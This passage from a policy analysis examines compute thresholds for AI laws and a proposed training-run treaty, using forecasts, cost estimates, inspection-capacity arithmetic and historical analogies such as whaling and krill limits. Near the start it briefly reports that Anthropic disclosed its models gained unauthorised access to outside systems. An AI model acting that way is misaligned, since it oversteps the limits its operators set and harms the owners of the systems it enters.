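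Belfield's case for letting the 10^26 threshold rise depends on the most capable models continuing to need the most compute. If that assumption already fails for some Claude models, raising the threshold would make the law cover fewer frontier models, as well as relieving developers who had fallen behind.

The disclosure is less useful for deciding where to set a ban. It shows that training runs below 10^26 can produce highly capable models, but a frontier model is not necessarily dangerous enough to prohibit. Combining the two California cases doesn't supply the missing evidence. The OpenAI models did real damage, but their training compute is secret. McCandlish gave an upper limit on compute for most Claude models without linking any of them to an incident. Anthropic has disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and matching those incidents to training totals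 would be a much better test.

Anthropic also developed these models when nobody capped training. McCandlish said only "most," so some Claude models may be larger, and he did not say whether the smaller ones learned from them. If they did, a treaty that had banned runs above 10^26 from the start might have delayed the smaller models too, but otherwise it would not have.

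## Estimates of the load a tighter threshold creates

The Claude models that California's law did not cover are a reason to set a threshold below 10^26 FLOP. The usual objection is that a lower threshold would cover too many developers, cost them too much and leave inspectors with more sites than they can watch. Researchers have forecast coverage in some detail, but there is much less evidence on costs and inspection capacity.

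### How many models exceed a fixed threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. It projects the total compute available for AI and divides it among models of different sizes.

They averaged two growth rates. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while Romeo Dean's forecast for the AI 2027 scenario puts growth in compute for all AI work at 3.4-fold a year. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight, which produces growth of 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that training released models takes 40 per cent of the compute for all AI work in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028, with the rest used to serve customers and run experiments.

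In the simulation, each year's largest run takes between 5 and 50 per cent of total training compute. Smaller models follow the pattern of 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest run used about 90 per cent of training compute and those in the next band down used about 9 per cent. The simulation fills each band with models until the band's compute runs out. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times and got these medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

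| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The totals are cumulative. Each year adds more models than the year before, but the total's growth rate slows from nearly 100 per cent in 2025 to 41 per cent in 2028.

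Kumar and Manning tested their method on the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their intervals. They had fitted the model to data from those same years, so this is a weaker test than the one for 2024, when they left out all of that year's data except the size of the largest run. They predicted 23 models above 10^25 for 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24.

Epoch AI now lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25, plus 22 that it thinks are below that threshold but could be above it. The list runs to mid-2025, and 33 is about halfway between the forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. The 10^25 forecast therefore roughly matched the count a few months after publication, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy for 2028.

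The 10^26 forecast is harder to check because only two models on the list have estimates above that number, Grok-3 at 4.6 x 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 x 10^26, and Epoch AI calls the second estimate speculative. Several others have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projection is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts use the same database, so they do not independently confirm each other. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 is a reason to suspect that both are somewhat high, since they extrapolate from years when developers usually trained a bigger model to get a better one.

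Outsiders' counts are also uncertain near the threshold. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training compute from its test scores. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Epoch estimated 4.6 x 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 1.0 x 10^24. A treaty body that relied on published test results would face the same problem, and it would get worse as training methods improved, because a small, efficient run can produce scores similar to those of a large, inefficient one.

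### Models, developers and runs

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the models. If most duties fall on the company rather than on each model, a regulator would have much less work than if it had to oversee 33 models separately.

Other adjustments raise the load. Both forecasts cover publicly known, finished models, whereas a treaty would cover training runs, including failed runs and those that produce models kept inside the company. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later variants once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, are a single entry. If a rule also covers companies that modify someone else's model, Kumar and Manning's totals are too low. For the EU, their totals could be too high, because the AI Act does not cover models available only elsewhere, such as in China, and may not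 cover video generators.

The database also omits many smaller models because it includes only notable ones, such as those that are widely cited, expensive or state of the art. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. It warned that the true total for thresholds that far below the frontier could easily be four times its projection.

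Comparing those 324 models with the 33 above 10^25 suggests that each tenfold cut in a threshold roughly triples the number of models above it. The earlier example of overloaded inspectors assumed a fivefold increase, so the real increase may be smaller, at least down to 10^23. Kumar and Manning consider their method unreliable below that level, but monitoring would start at 10^22 under the MIRI draft.

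### The load under each default

The load grows even if the threshold is frozen. Kumar and Manning also simulated thresholds tied to the largest run so far. Under these, the load stays flat, with about 15 new models a year coming within a factor of ten of the largest run (90 per cent interval of 6 to 35 over the whole period).

The simulation did not include a falling threshold, but its results allow a rough estimate. In a typical year it produces 8 models within half a power of ten of the largest run, 15 within one power and 23 within one and a half, so each power of ten contains about 15 new models a year. If a treaty had set its threshold at 10^25 in 2025 and cut it to a third every year, the threshold would be 3.7 x 10^23 by 2028, or 1.4 powers of ten lower. That would add about 21 models to the 48 forecast to exceed 10^25 in 2028 alone.

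| Default since 2025 | Threshold in 2028 (FLOP) | New notable models above it in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to stay at a tenth of the largest run | about 10^27 | 15 |
| Frozen | 10^25 | 48 |
| Falls to a third each year | 3.7 x 10^23 | about 70 |

The last figure is the least reliable, because it includes models of sizes that are often missing from the database. Correcting for that with Epoch AI's two ratios gives a figure between 140 and 280. Even so, a regulator that could not cope with the falling threshold would probably struggle with the frozen one a few years later. In the simulation, freezing the threshold instead of letting it rise triples the year's intake.

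These figures are for a world without a ban. If a treaty prohibited training above 10^24, the only lawful runs to monitor would be those between the monitoring threshold and the ban. There might be more of these than forecast, because developers who could no longer train one large model might train several smaller ones.

Kumar and Manning suggest that governments facing such growth either add staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or exclude some models from the rules. Epoch AI similarly concludes that a regulator must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. Neither source considers what the excluded models would be able to do by then, and those capabilities are why Barnett and others want the threshold to fall.

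### How the EU can change its number

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the EU's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it, as possible reasons for a change.

The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the main law gives it. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the member governments sit, have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the new number takes effect. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, an emergency change lapses unless both superpowers approve it.

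The Commission had not used the power by July 2025, when its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models kept the 10^25 figure. An easy procedure does not guarantee frequent revision. But it lets an overloaded EU regulator ask for relief from a body that can grant it, whereas a deadlocked treaty has no such body.

### What compliance costs

Estimates of what these rules cost developers are scarce. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act does not include the cost of the duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later. The US Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in 2024 under the executive order that Trump later revoked. It estimated that the reports would take all the affected companies together about 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $1 million even at $200 an hour.

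Reports cost little, however, compared with the other duties a threshold can trigger. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) proposed that American developers of models above 10^25 FLOP should also publish a risk report every six months, engage an independent evaluator, test their defences against intruders and certify each year that they had followed their own safety framework. It does not estimate the cost of these duties. Most of them apply to the company as a whole. Only the system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, is tied to individual releases, and it is required only if the new model is materially more capable in a dangerous area or has weaker safeguards.

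Compliance costs that don't grow with the size of a run weigh more heavily on small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million in chip rental. That is in line with Anthropic's remark, cited by Epoch AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, since Epoch AI estimates that the model used 3.4 x 10^25 FLOP. If compliance cost $1 million for each large run, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add about 14 per cent to the cost of a 10^25 run but only about 0.14 per cent to the cost of a run a hundred times as large.

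The cost of compliance relative to training also changes over time. If the computing performance that a dollar buys keeps growing by 49 per cent a year, a 10^25 run will cost about $2.1 million after three years, and the $1 million of compliance will add nearly half to that. If the threshold also falls to a third of its level each year, a run just above it will cost about $78,000, and compliance will cost almost thirteen times as much as the training. Few developers would bother with such a run. A monitoring rule with high fixed costs can thus become, without anyone voting for it, close to a ban as its threshold falls.

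### The fight over Anthropic's draft bill

The argument about fixed costs became public in 2026, when Anthropic tried to turn its framework into federal law. Politico published a confidential draft of the bill on 16 October, and David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked it the next day. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" but predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

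Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with five principles for AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cut-off, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Smaller firms and independent developers would therefore have to follow rules meant for much more advanced systems, and well-funded laboratories could absorb the cost more easily. EconoTimes reports no dollar figure from him.

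The hundredfold gap probably overstates how far behind the covered developers would be. The biggest run known to Epoch AI is about 5 x 10^26. More importantly, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. A cut-off near 10^27 would have missed them. But Sacks is right that start-ups can reach 10^25. Kumar and Manning describe Inflection, Mistral and xAI as relative newcomers. All three are on Epoch AI's list, and Inflection reported a run of about 10^25 for Inflection-2.

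Anthropic's main answer is to pair the compute threshold with a financial one. Its framework applies only to developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $200 million could train a 10^26 model and have no obligations under it. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, an earlier Anthropic proposal, suggested revenue of around $100 million as a possible cut-off, so Anthropic has moved towards exempting more companies.

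The leaked bill would spare start-ups only if it keeps that second test. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calling the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". If the translation is faithful on this point, the bill already meets most of the condition Sacks set in October.

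Anthropic would adjust the $500 million revenue threshold for inflation but not for the AI industry's rapid growth. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion in August, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. If AI revenue keeps rising across the economy, a revenue test adjusted only for inflation will catch more companies each year, for the same reason that a fixed compute threshold does. The framework asks a government agency to review both criteria at least once a year, which would help if the agency acted on its reviews.

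Sacks and Amodei had already clashed over regulation in August. After criticism on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He added that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because powerful models take so much compute to train and run. Sacks then objected that a "DMV for AI" would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn compares AI companies with restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety and labour rules that chains find easier to follow. The comparison shows that fixed costs need not destroy competition, but a developer's compliance costs, unlike a restaurant's, might grow every year relative to its other costs.

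The queue objection fits Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act better than it fits the leaked bill, which is a rival proposal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release, so the number of models above the threshold would directly affect how long each developer waits. Under the leaked bill, no model would wait for permission. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and could do so only over an imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 counts as catastrophic.

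Safety advocates criticised the draft from the other side, because evaluators would certify themselves and companies could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI said the evaluators would end up competing to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A low compliance bill may therefore only mean that the checks are poor. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's limits on state laws, and Cimino says the company is open to discussing its risk thresholds, meaning the levels of damage rather than the 10^25 figure.

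### Whether a treaty could exempt small developers

The size test works for domestic regulation, where the regulator wants to hear from a few rich companies and can tolerate missing the others for a while, but not for a treaty ban. If a model trained with 5 x 10^24 FLOP is too dangerous to exist, it is just as dangerous when a company with no revenue trains it. The exemption for small companies also gets worse over time, because algorithmic progress keeps lowering the budget a developer needs to reach a given capability.

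A revenue test also suits companies better than governments. A military laboratory sells nothing, and its research budget may be secret. The spending test in Anthropic's framework might cover such a laboratory, but a treaty party would have to trust its rival's accounts of who spent what. Compute appeals to treaty drafters because inspectors can measure it without auditing anyone's finances.

Parts of the remedy do transfer to monitoring. If small runs need only a declaration and inspectors concentrate on the largest runs, the treaty ranks developers by compute, which inspectors can check, instead of by revenue. The treaty's parties could also pay for the inspections. Under the domestic proposals, a developer bears much of the cost of its inspection, but treaty inspections mainly benefit other governments, so those governments could reasonably share the cost. Either step would weaken the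 argument that a falling monitoring threshold favours large firms.

Exempting a developer from a duty also means giving up information. Mowshowitz points out that under Anthropic's draft, the government's only view inside a laboratory is likely to come from the evaluator that the laboratory picks. If a treaty exempted small developers completely, inspectors would have no such view of them and would learn late if small runs had become dangerous. MIRI invites narrower exemptions, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These would reduce the burden of strict rules on useful work, but some of that burden would move from developers to inspectors, who would have to decide whether each run qualified.

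### How long sixteen chips take

A training run's duration is its total FLOP divided by the cluster's speed. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full use, so sixteen of them would take about 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban in MIRI's draft. MIRI gives the same figure. Real training doesn't keep chips fully busy, and at 40 per cent of full speed the same cluster would need about five years.

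The 730 days are the draft's safety margin for clusters outside monitored facilities. MIRI thinks a training run that long would be unprecedented and that somebody might notice it. The margin shrinks quickly if the ban threshold falls to a third of its previous level each year while the sixteen-chip limit stays the same.

| Years of cuts | Ban (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | H100s that would need 730 days |
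|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 730 days | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 x 10^23 | 243 days | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 x 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 x 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 |

After three years, someone with a lawful, unmonitored cluster could exceed the training threshold in less than a month. The limit on unmonitored clusters therefore has to fall along with the training threshold, and by the third year it would be below the capacity of a single H100. The limit should be set in operations per second rather than in chips, because a chip limit would loosen with every new generation of hardware.

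Lowering the cluster limit imposes burdens that lowering the training threshold does not, because the limit applies to everyone who owns the hardware, including those who use it to run existing models or simulate the weather. A university with twelve H100s would comply at signing. A year later, with a limit of about five, it would have to move most of them to a monitored site or accept inspectors, even if it had never trained a large model.

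The ban and the limit of sixteen chips need not start falling at the same time. If the parties thought a 90-day margin gave inspectors enough time, the ban could fall threefold a year for almost two years before the chip limit had to change. If the ban started at 10^25, they would have four years. A higher starting point therefore delays the need to lower the chip limit under an automatic schedule, but it also permits more capable models in the meantime.

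Lowering the monitoring threshold causes problems sooner. MIRI set it at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident. If it fell to a third of its value each year, it would be 3.7 x 10^20 FLOP after three years. Sixteen H100s would reach that in six and a half hours, instead of the week they need to reach 10^22, and one H100 would reach it in a little over four days. The registration duty looked like the best candidate for an automatically falling threshold because declaring a run takes little effort. But a duty that covers anyone who leaves one chip running over a long weekend would produce a huge number of declarations and many accidental violations.

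### What inspectors can cover

MIRI doubts that even its starting limit is enforceable, conceding that a cluster of sixteen H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". It does not estimate how many sites inspectors could cover. It does compare a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips with a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000, which isolates the effect of size because each run would take about twelve days at full speed.

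Smaller clusters use much less electricity. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them use about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a town. A thousand use 0.7 megawatts, which is still an industrial load, and sixteen use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. If the ban threshold fell 27-fold, from 10^24 to 3.7 x 10^22, a cluster of 37 chips could complete a run at the new limit in the same twelve days.

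Nuclear inspections give a rough idea of what an international body can manage. The International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards around 1,300 facilities and other sites and carries out roughly 3,000 inspections a year. A million AI chips housed 100,000 to a building would make ten sites, well within reach of an agency that size. Housed 1,000 to a building, they would make a thousand sites, close to the IAEA's whole load. In groups of seventeen, just over MIRI's limit, they would make nearly 59,000. Most chips are in large data centres, so the real number would be far lower, but the calculation shows that the cluster limit, more than the number of chips in the world, determines how many places inspectors might have to visit.

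The comparison understates the AI inspectors' work in one respect. An AI agency under the MIRI draft would have to approve individual runs and check their code against a list of permitted methods, which is slower than confirming how many chips a building contains. If each tenfold cut in the threshold triples the number of models above it, the 324 above 10^23 would imply around a thousand above 10^22, accumulated over several years, and each finished model may involve many separate runs. But the comparison overstates the work of monitoring large sites. Inspectors can meter chips continuously once a site is under monitoring, so a large site need not take much more of their time than a small one.

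Load is therefore a weak objection to lowering a threshold while it stays within the range of large data centres, because the number of models there grows by tens or hundreds a year and the parties can hire more staff. The objection becomes much stronger once the cluster limit has to follow the threshold down to a few chips, because an 11-kilowatt cluster looks like other equipment however many inspectors there are. A clause that lowers the ban automatically could stop at the amount of compute the largest unmonitored cluster can perform in 90 days. With the MIRI draft's limit of sixteen H100s, that is about 1.2 x 10^23 FLOP, which a ban that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell to a third each year would reach in just under two years.

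## Historical limits that went unrevised

No treaty has yet deadlocked over a compute threshold, so evidence about the effects of deadlock has to come from limits on other things. Four such limits differ in useful ways: American export controls on fast computers, the American duty to report large cash transactions, the international ban on commercial whaling, and the rules for catching krill off Antarctica.

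### Export limits that desktop computers overtook

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell fast computers to many countries, because weapons designers and codebreakers could use the machines. Officials measured speed in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). At the start of the decade they treated any machine above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer, and in 1994 the Clinton administration raised that figure to 1,500. From 1996, sales to about fifty countries, including Russia, China and India, needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian ones.

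The 7,000 figure matched the findings of a study for the government. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, proposed that a workable limit has a floor and a ceiling. It must be above the speed of any computer that governments can no longer keep out of foreign hands, because an unenforceable rule only burdens honest sellers, and below the speed that the dangerous uses need. If the floor rises above the ceiling, no limit will work.

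According to a 1998 summary by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the study found military uses clustered at about 7,000 MTOPS and at or above 10,000. It also concluded that controls below 7,000 would cost too much, become steadily less effective and damage the credibility of export controls. If that floor rose as fast as processors improved, doubling every eighteen months or so, it would reach the second cluster in about nine months. GAO thought the study had too little empirical evidence that exports of the computers could not be controlled. The authors disagreed, and the record of a U.S. Senate hearing includes part of the argument.

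Then, in 1997, it emerged that American-made computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese facilities with possible military links. Congress responded with a law requiring exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those fifty countries. The president could change that threshold only after giving Congress 180 days to review the change.

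| Announced | Notification threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| November 1997 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Because of the review period, the rise to 6,500 that President Clinton announced in July 1999 could not take effect until January. In the meantime, Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to fall under the controls. The Commerce Department also released a second government study around then, which had found the technology "evolving at an astounding rate". Congress cut the review period to 60 days in 2000.

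Like a frozen compute threshold, the 2,000 limit became tighter in some ways and looser in others. It covered more and more ordinary machines, but buyers could get around it by linking several slower computers to do the work of a fast one. Fergusson (2003), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, therefore counts both clusters and single machines as high-performance computers.

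The threshold rose 95-fold between July 1999 and January 2002, which should worry anyone who favours a strict default. Doubling every eighteen months explains only a threefold rise over that period, or a 16-fold rise since 1996. One possible explanation is that the old limit had become so absurd that it lost its defenders, and officials then loosened it further than the technology required. Another is that officials were right to loosen it that much, because ordinary business servers with many processors had made the old measure nearly meaningless. It is hard to choose between these explanations because nobody measured whether the controls delayed any weapons programmes.

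The test carries over well to AI. The floor would be the most training compute someone can get from chips that inspectors don't monitor, which is about 1.2 x 10^23 FLOP in 90 days under MIRI's cluster limit. Suppose the ceiling, the least compute that produces a dangerous model, is 10^26 FLOP today. The gap is then roughly 800-fold, and algorithmic progress would close it in about six years if efficiency tripled each year, or in less than three if it grew tenfold each year. The main problem in the 1990s was a rising floor. Under a compute treaty the ceiling would fall too, and the gap would close sooner if the parties failed to keep the floor from rising.

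### Fifty years of cash reports

American banks must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The Treasury set that limit in 1972 to help investigators find tax evaders and criminals, and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that an adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Banks must therefore report much smaller transactions, in real terms, than they did in 1972.

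The Treasury could have raised the limit by regulation at any time, and no rival government could have vetoed the change. But banks pay to produce the reports, so the agencies that benefit from them and receive them free have little reason to ask for fewer. In 2020, GAO examined industry proposals to double the limit. Banks' associations supported the change to reduce banks' costs, while law enforcement agencies worried about losing financial intelligence. Doubling the limit would have removed 65 per cent of the reports that banks filed in 2018.

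The number of reports filed each year has risen by about 62 per cent since 2002, and GAO thinks inflation may be part of the reason. Banks filed more than 15 million in 2006, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008), even though the rules let them exempt some customers. Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million between 2014 and 2023, or nearly 17 million a year. If the limit had been adjusted for inflation, they would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer in every year since 2014, leaving fewer than two million a year.

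GAO found that law enforcement used only a small portion of the reports. GAO believes the government could cut the number of unused reports without making the system less useful to investigators. The low rate of use shows that a duty can expand for half a century without anyone demonstrating that the extra coverage is worth having. It doesn't prove that the unused reports were worthless, because nobody knows in advance which customers will become suspects, and a searchable database can hold millions of records that nobody opens.

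Recent attempts to change the number have gone in both directions. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2025 that would raise it to $30,000 and index it to inflation. The same year, the Treasury temporarily lowered it to $200 for money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in some areas near the Mexican border, and later raised that to $1,000.

Of the four cases, this is the most encouraging for a strict default on registration. The limit tightened sevenfold in real terms, yet banks went on filing and the system didn't collapse. The comparison is weaker on speed, because prices rose by only about 4 per cent a year. Computing per dollar is improving by 49 per cent a year, and at that rate a training run of fixed size becomes seven times cheaper in five years, whereas the cash limit took fifty-one years to tighten as much. Banks also had decades to automate their paperwork, while a treaty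 body that received new classes of training run every year might not have its forms ready in time.

### A whaling ban that three-quarters must lift

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits in an annex to its treaty. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), changing the annex takes a three-fourths majority, while ordinary resolutions need a simple majority. In 1982, members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set the limit for all commercial whaling at zero from the 1985/86 season.

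The International Whaling Commission meant its zero catch limit for commercial whaling to be provisional. It committed to a comprehensive assessment of the limit's effects by 1990, after which it would consider other catch limits. But the rule didn't provide for what would happen if members failed to agree on a new limit, so the limit stayed at zero.

The commission eventually had a formula for calculating safe catches, but no agreed system of inspection and control to go with it. Negotiations on such a system began in 1994 and failed twelve years later, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a group that campaigns against whaling. The agency adds that most commission members supported the moratorium anyway. Whaling countries therefore could not get the ban lifted by meeting a known scientific standard. Any AI treaty that promises to relax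 its threshold once developers can show that larger models are safe runs the same risk.

At the commission's 2018 meeting in Brazil, the three-fourths rule blocked changes to the annex from both sides. Japan proposed to allow commercial catches again. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, also lists a new committee on sustainable whaling among Japan's proposals. Earth Island Institute's *IWC Rejects Japan's Push for Commercial Whaling* reports that the plan lost by 41 votes to 27. It needed 51 of the 68 votes. A proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic won a majority, 39 to 25, but failed because that was only 61 per cent of the vote.

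Countries that opposed the zero limit found ways around it. Under the treaty, a member isn't bound by a new limit if it formally objects in time, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected. Norway still hunts under its objection. Japan withdrew its objection but continued to catch whales under an exemption for scientific research. Iceland had not objected, so it left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the ban. Japan left in 2019, after its defeat in Brazil, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. But it stopped hunting in the Antarctic, so its departure didn't fully restore its earlier whaling.

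Exit also changed who was left to vote. In 2024 the remaining members passed a resolution supporting the moratorium by 37 votes to 12. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* notes that the European Union had proposed the resolution in response to an expansion of Japanese whaling, and that Japan no longer had a vote. The strict side had become more dominant within the commission but had less influence over one of the few countries it most wanted to restrain.

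Even with those gaps, whalers kill far fewer whales than they did in 1986. Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* gives 6,718 whales killed that year and 1,213 in 2023, a fall of 82 per cent. Of the 2023 total, whalers killed 550 under objections or reservations or in breach of the rules, and countries outside the commission killed another 294. Indigenous communities, whose whaling the ban permits, caught most of the rest.

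Some stocks have also recovered strongly. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic have grown from a few hundred in the 1950s to about 25,000, close to their number before whaling. The moratorium was only partly responsible, since members had already protected humpbacks in the southern hemisphere in 1963, and catches of several species had collapsed because few whales were left. Antarctic blue whales, which also gained protection in the 1960s, are still far below their original numbers. The strict limit seems to have helped achieve its purpose, but slowly and together with earlier limits.

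The opt-out is the weak point of this precedent for an AI ban. Norway's whaling didn't undo the benefit of other countries' restraint, because every whale spared is a gain. But one exempt superpower may be enough to defeat a treaty that bans training runs that could produce a catastrophic model. The draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids this by letting a single rejection block an amendment for everyone, but that makes deadlock more likely.

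### Two krill rules in the same deadlock

Krill are small, shrimp-like animals that whales, seals and penguins eat. People turn them into fish feed, pet food and dietary supplements. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), whose members are 26 countries and the European Union, decides by consensus how much fleets may catch. Until 2024, two of its rules limited krill fishing in the south-west Atlantic, and they had opposite defaults.

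One rule caps the total catch of Antarctic krill at 620,000 tonnes a season. Members of the commission that regulates the fishery set this cap in 1991 by adding up the largest past catches from each area. Trathan, Friedlaender and colleagues, in *The fishery for Antarctic krill*, find little scientific basis for it. Surveys since 1991 have suggested that 5.61 million tonnes might be sustainable, but the lower cap has no expiry date and applies until members agree on how to divide up a larger catch.

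The other rule, dating from 2009, split the 620,000 tonnes among four areas so that vessels could not take all of it from one place. It expired unless members renewed it, and by 2024 they were renewing it one year at a time.

CCAMLR's 2024 meeting report shows how renewal failed. Members were negotiating a package that would allow higher catches and create a protected area near the Antarctic Peninsula. When the talks stalled, the chair proposed renewing the area limits for another year. Most members agreed, but China did not. It called the expiry "a natural outcome of its text" and argued that fishing might not change much, since sea ice and the industry's voluntary closed zones already constrained the vessels. Even the association of krill-fishing companies called the lapse a move in the wrong direction.

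An observer interviewed for Mongabay's *More krill fishing and no new protected areas for Antarctic seas* (2024) partly blamed the members who wanted stricter rules. By his account, delegates had come close to a deal in South Korea that summer, but some members then asked for lower catch limits, and China withdrew. He suggested that the collapse of the package also led China to block the renewal. If he is right, the members who wanted stricter rules pushed for more and lost what they already had. Their bargaining position was weak because the existing limit would lapse without an agreement to renew it.

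The effect appeared within a season, as CCAMLR's 2025 fishery report shows.

| Area | Limit until 2024 (tonnes) | Catch in 2023/24 | Catch in 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Peninsula | 155,000 | 164,641 | 359,266 |
| South Orkney Islands | 279,000 | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| South Georgia | 279,000 | 156,920 | 5,022 |
| South Sandwich Islands | 93,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All areas | 620,000 | 498,350 | 624,918 |

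Vessels took more than half of the total catch near the Antarctic Peninsula, 2.3 times the old limit there. The fleet reached the overall cap, and the fishery closed on 1 August 2025, four months before the season's end and for the first time in its history. Reaching the cap took one season. Trathan and colleagues had projected from the trend since 2012 that it would happen within six years, but warned that it might happen faster without the area limits.

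The commission's scientists agreed that such a catch near the peninsula would have been impossible under the old rule, and that the overall cap isn't precautionary on its own, but they did not find that the catch had damaged the ecosystem. CCAMLR's 2025 Scientific Committee report cautions that measures of how concentrated the fishing is don't directly measure its effect on wildlife. Sea ice and the movements of krill may also have influenced where vessels went, and the peninsula catch was about half of a limit that scientists had previously considered for that area. But a coalition of conservation groups analyzed ship-tracking data and found more fishing in straits where many krill-eating animals feed. The lapse quickly produced the concentration that members had feared, but whether it harmed penguins or whales is still unknown.

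Meanwhile, the overall cap worked. Vessels exceeded it by less than 1 per cent, because they report their catches every five days and the fishery closes when the total gets close. The same members, with the same vetoes and dispute, kept one limit and lost the other, mainly because the two texts set different defaults for when members could not agree. The comparison is imperfect because the two rules restricted different things, but it isolates the effect of a default better than any other evidence in these four cases.

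The cap also tests the idea that a default neither side likes will push them towards a deal. Fishing countries want to catch more than 620,000 tonnes and conservation-minded countries want the area limits back, but either change needs everyone's consent. Members failed to agree on a replacement in October 2025, and the fishery closed early again on 12 August 2026 (Walters 2026, *The krill crisis*). The next round of talks also ended without new krill rules (Heath 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*; Heilprin 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*), so two early closures have not been enough to produce a deal.

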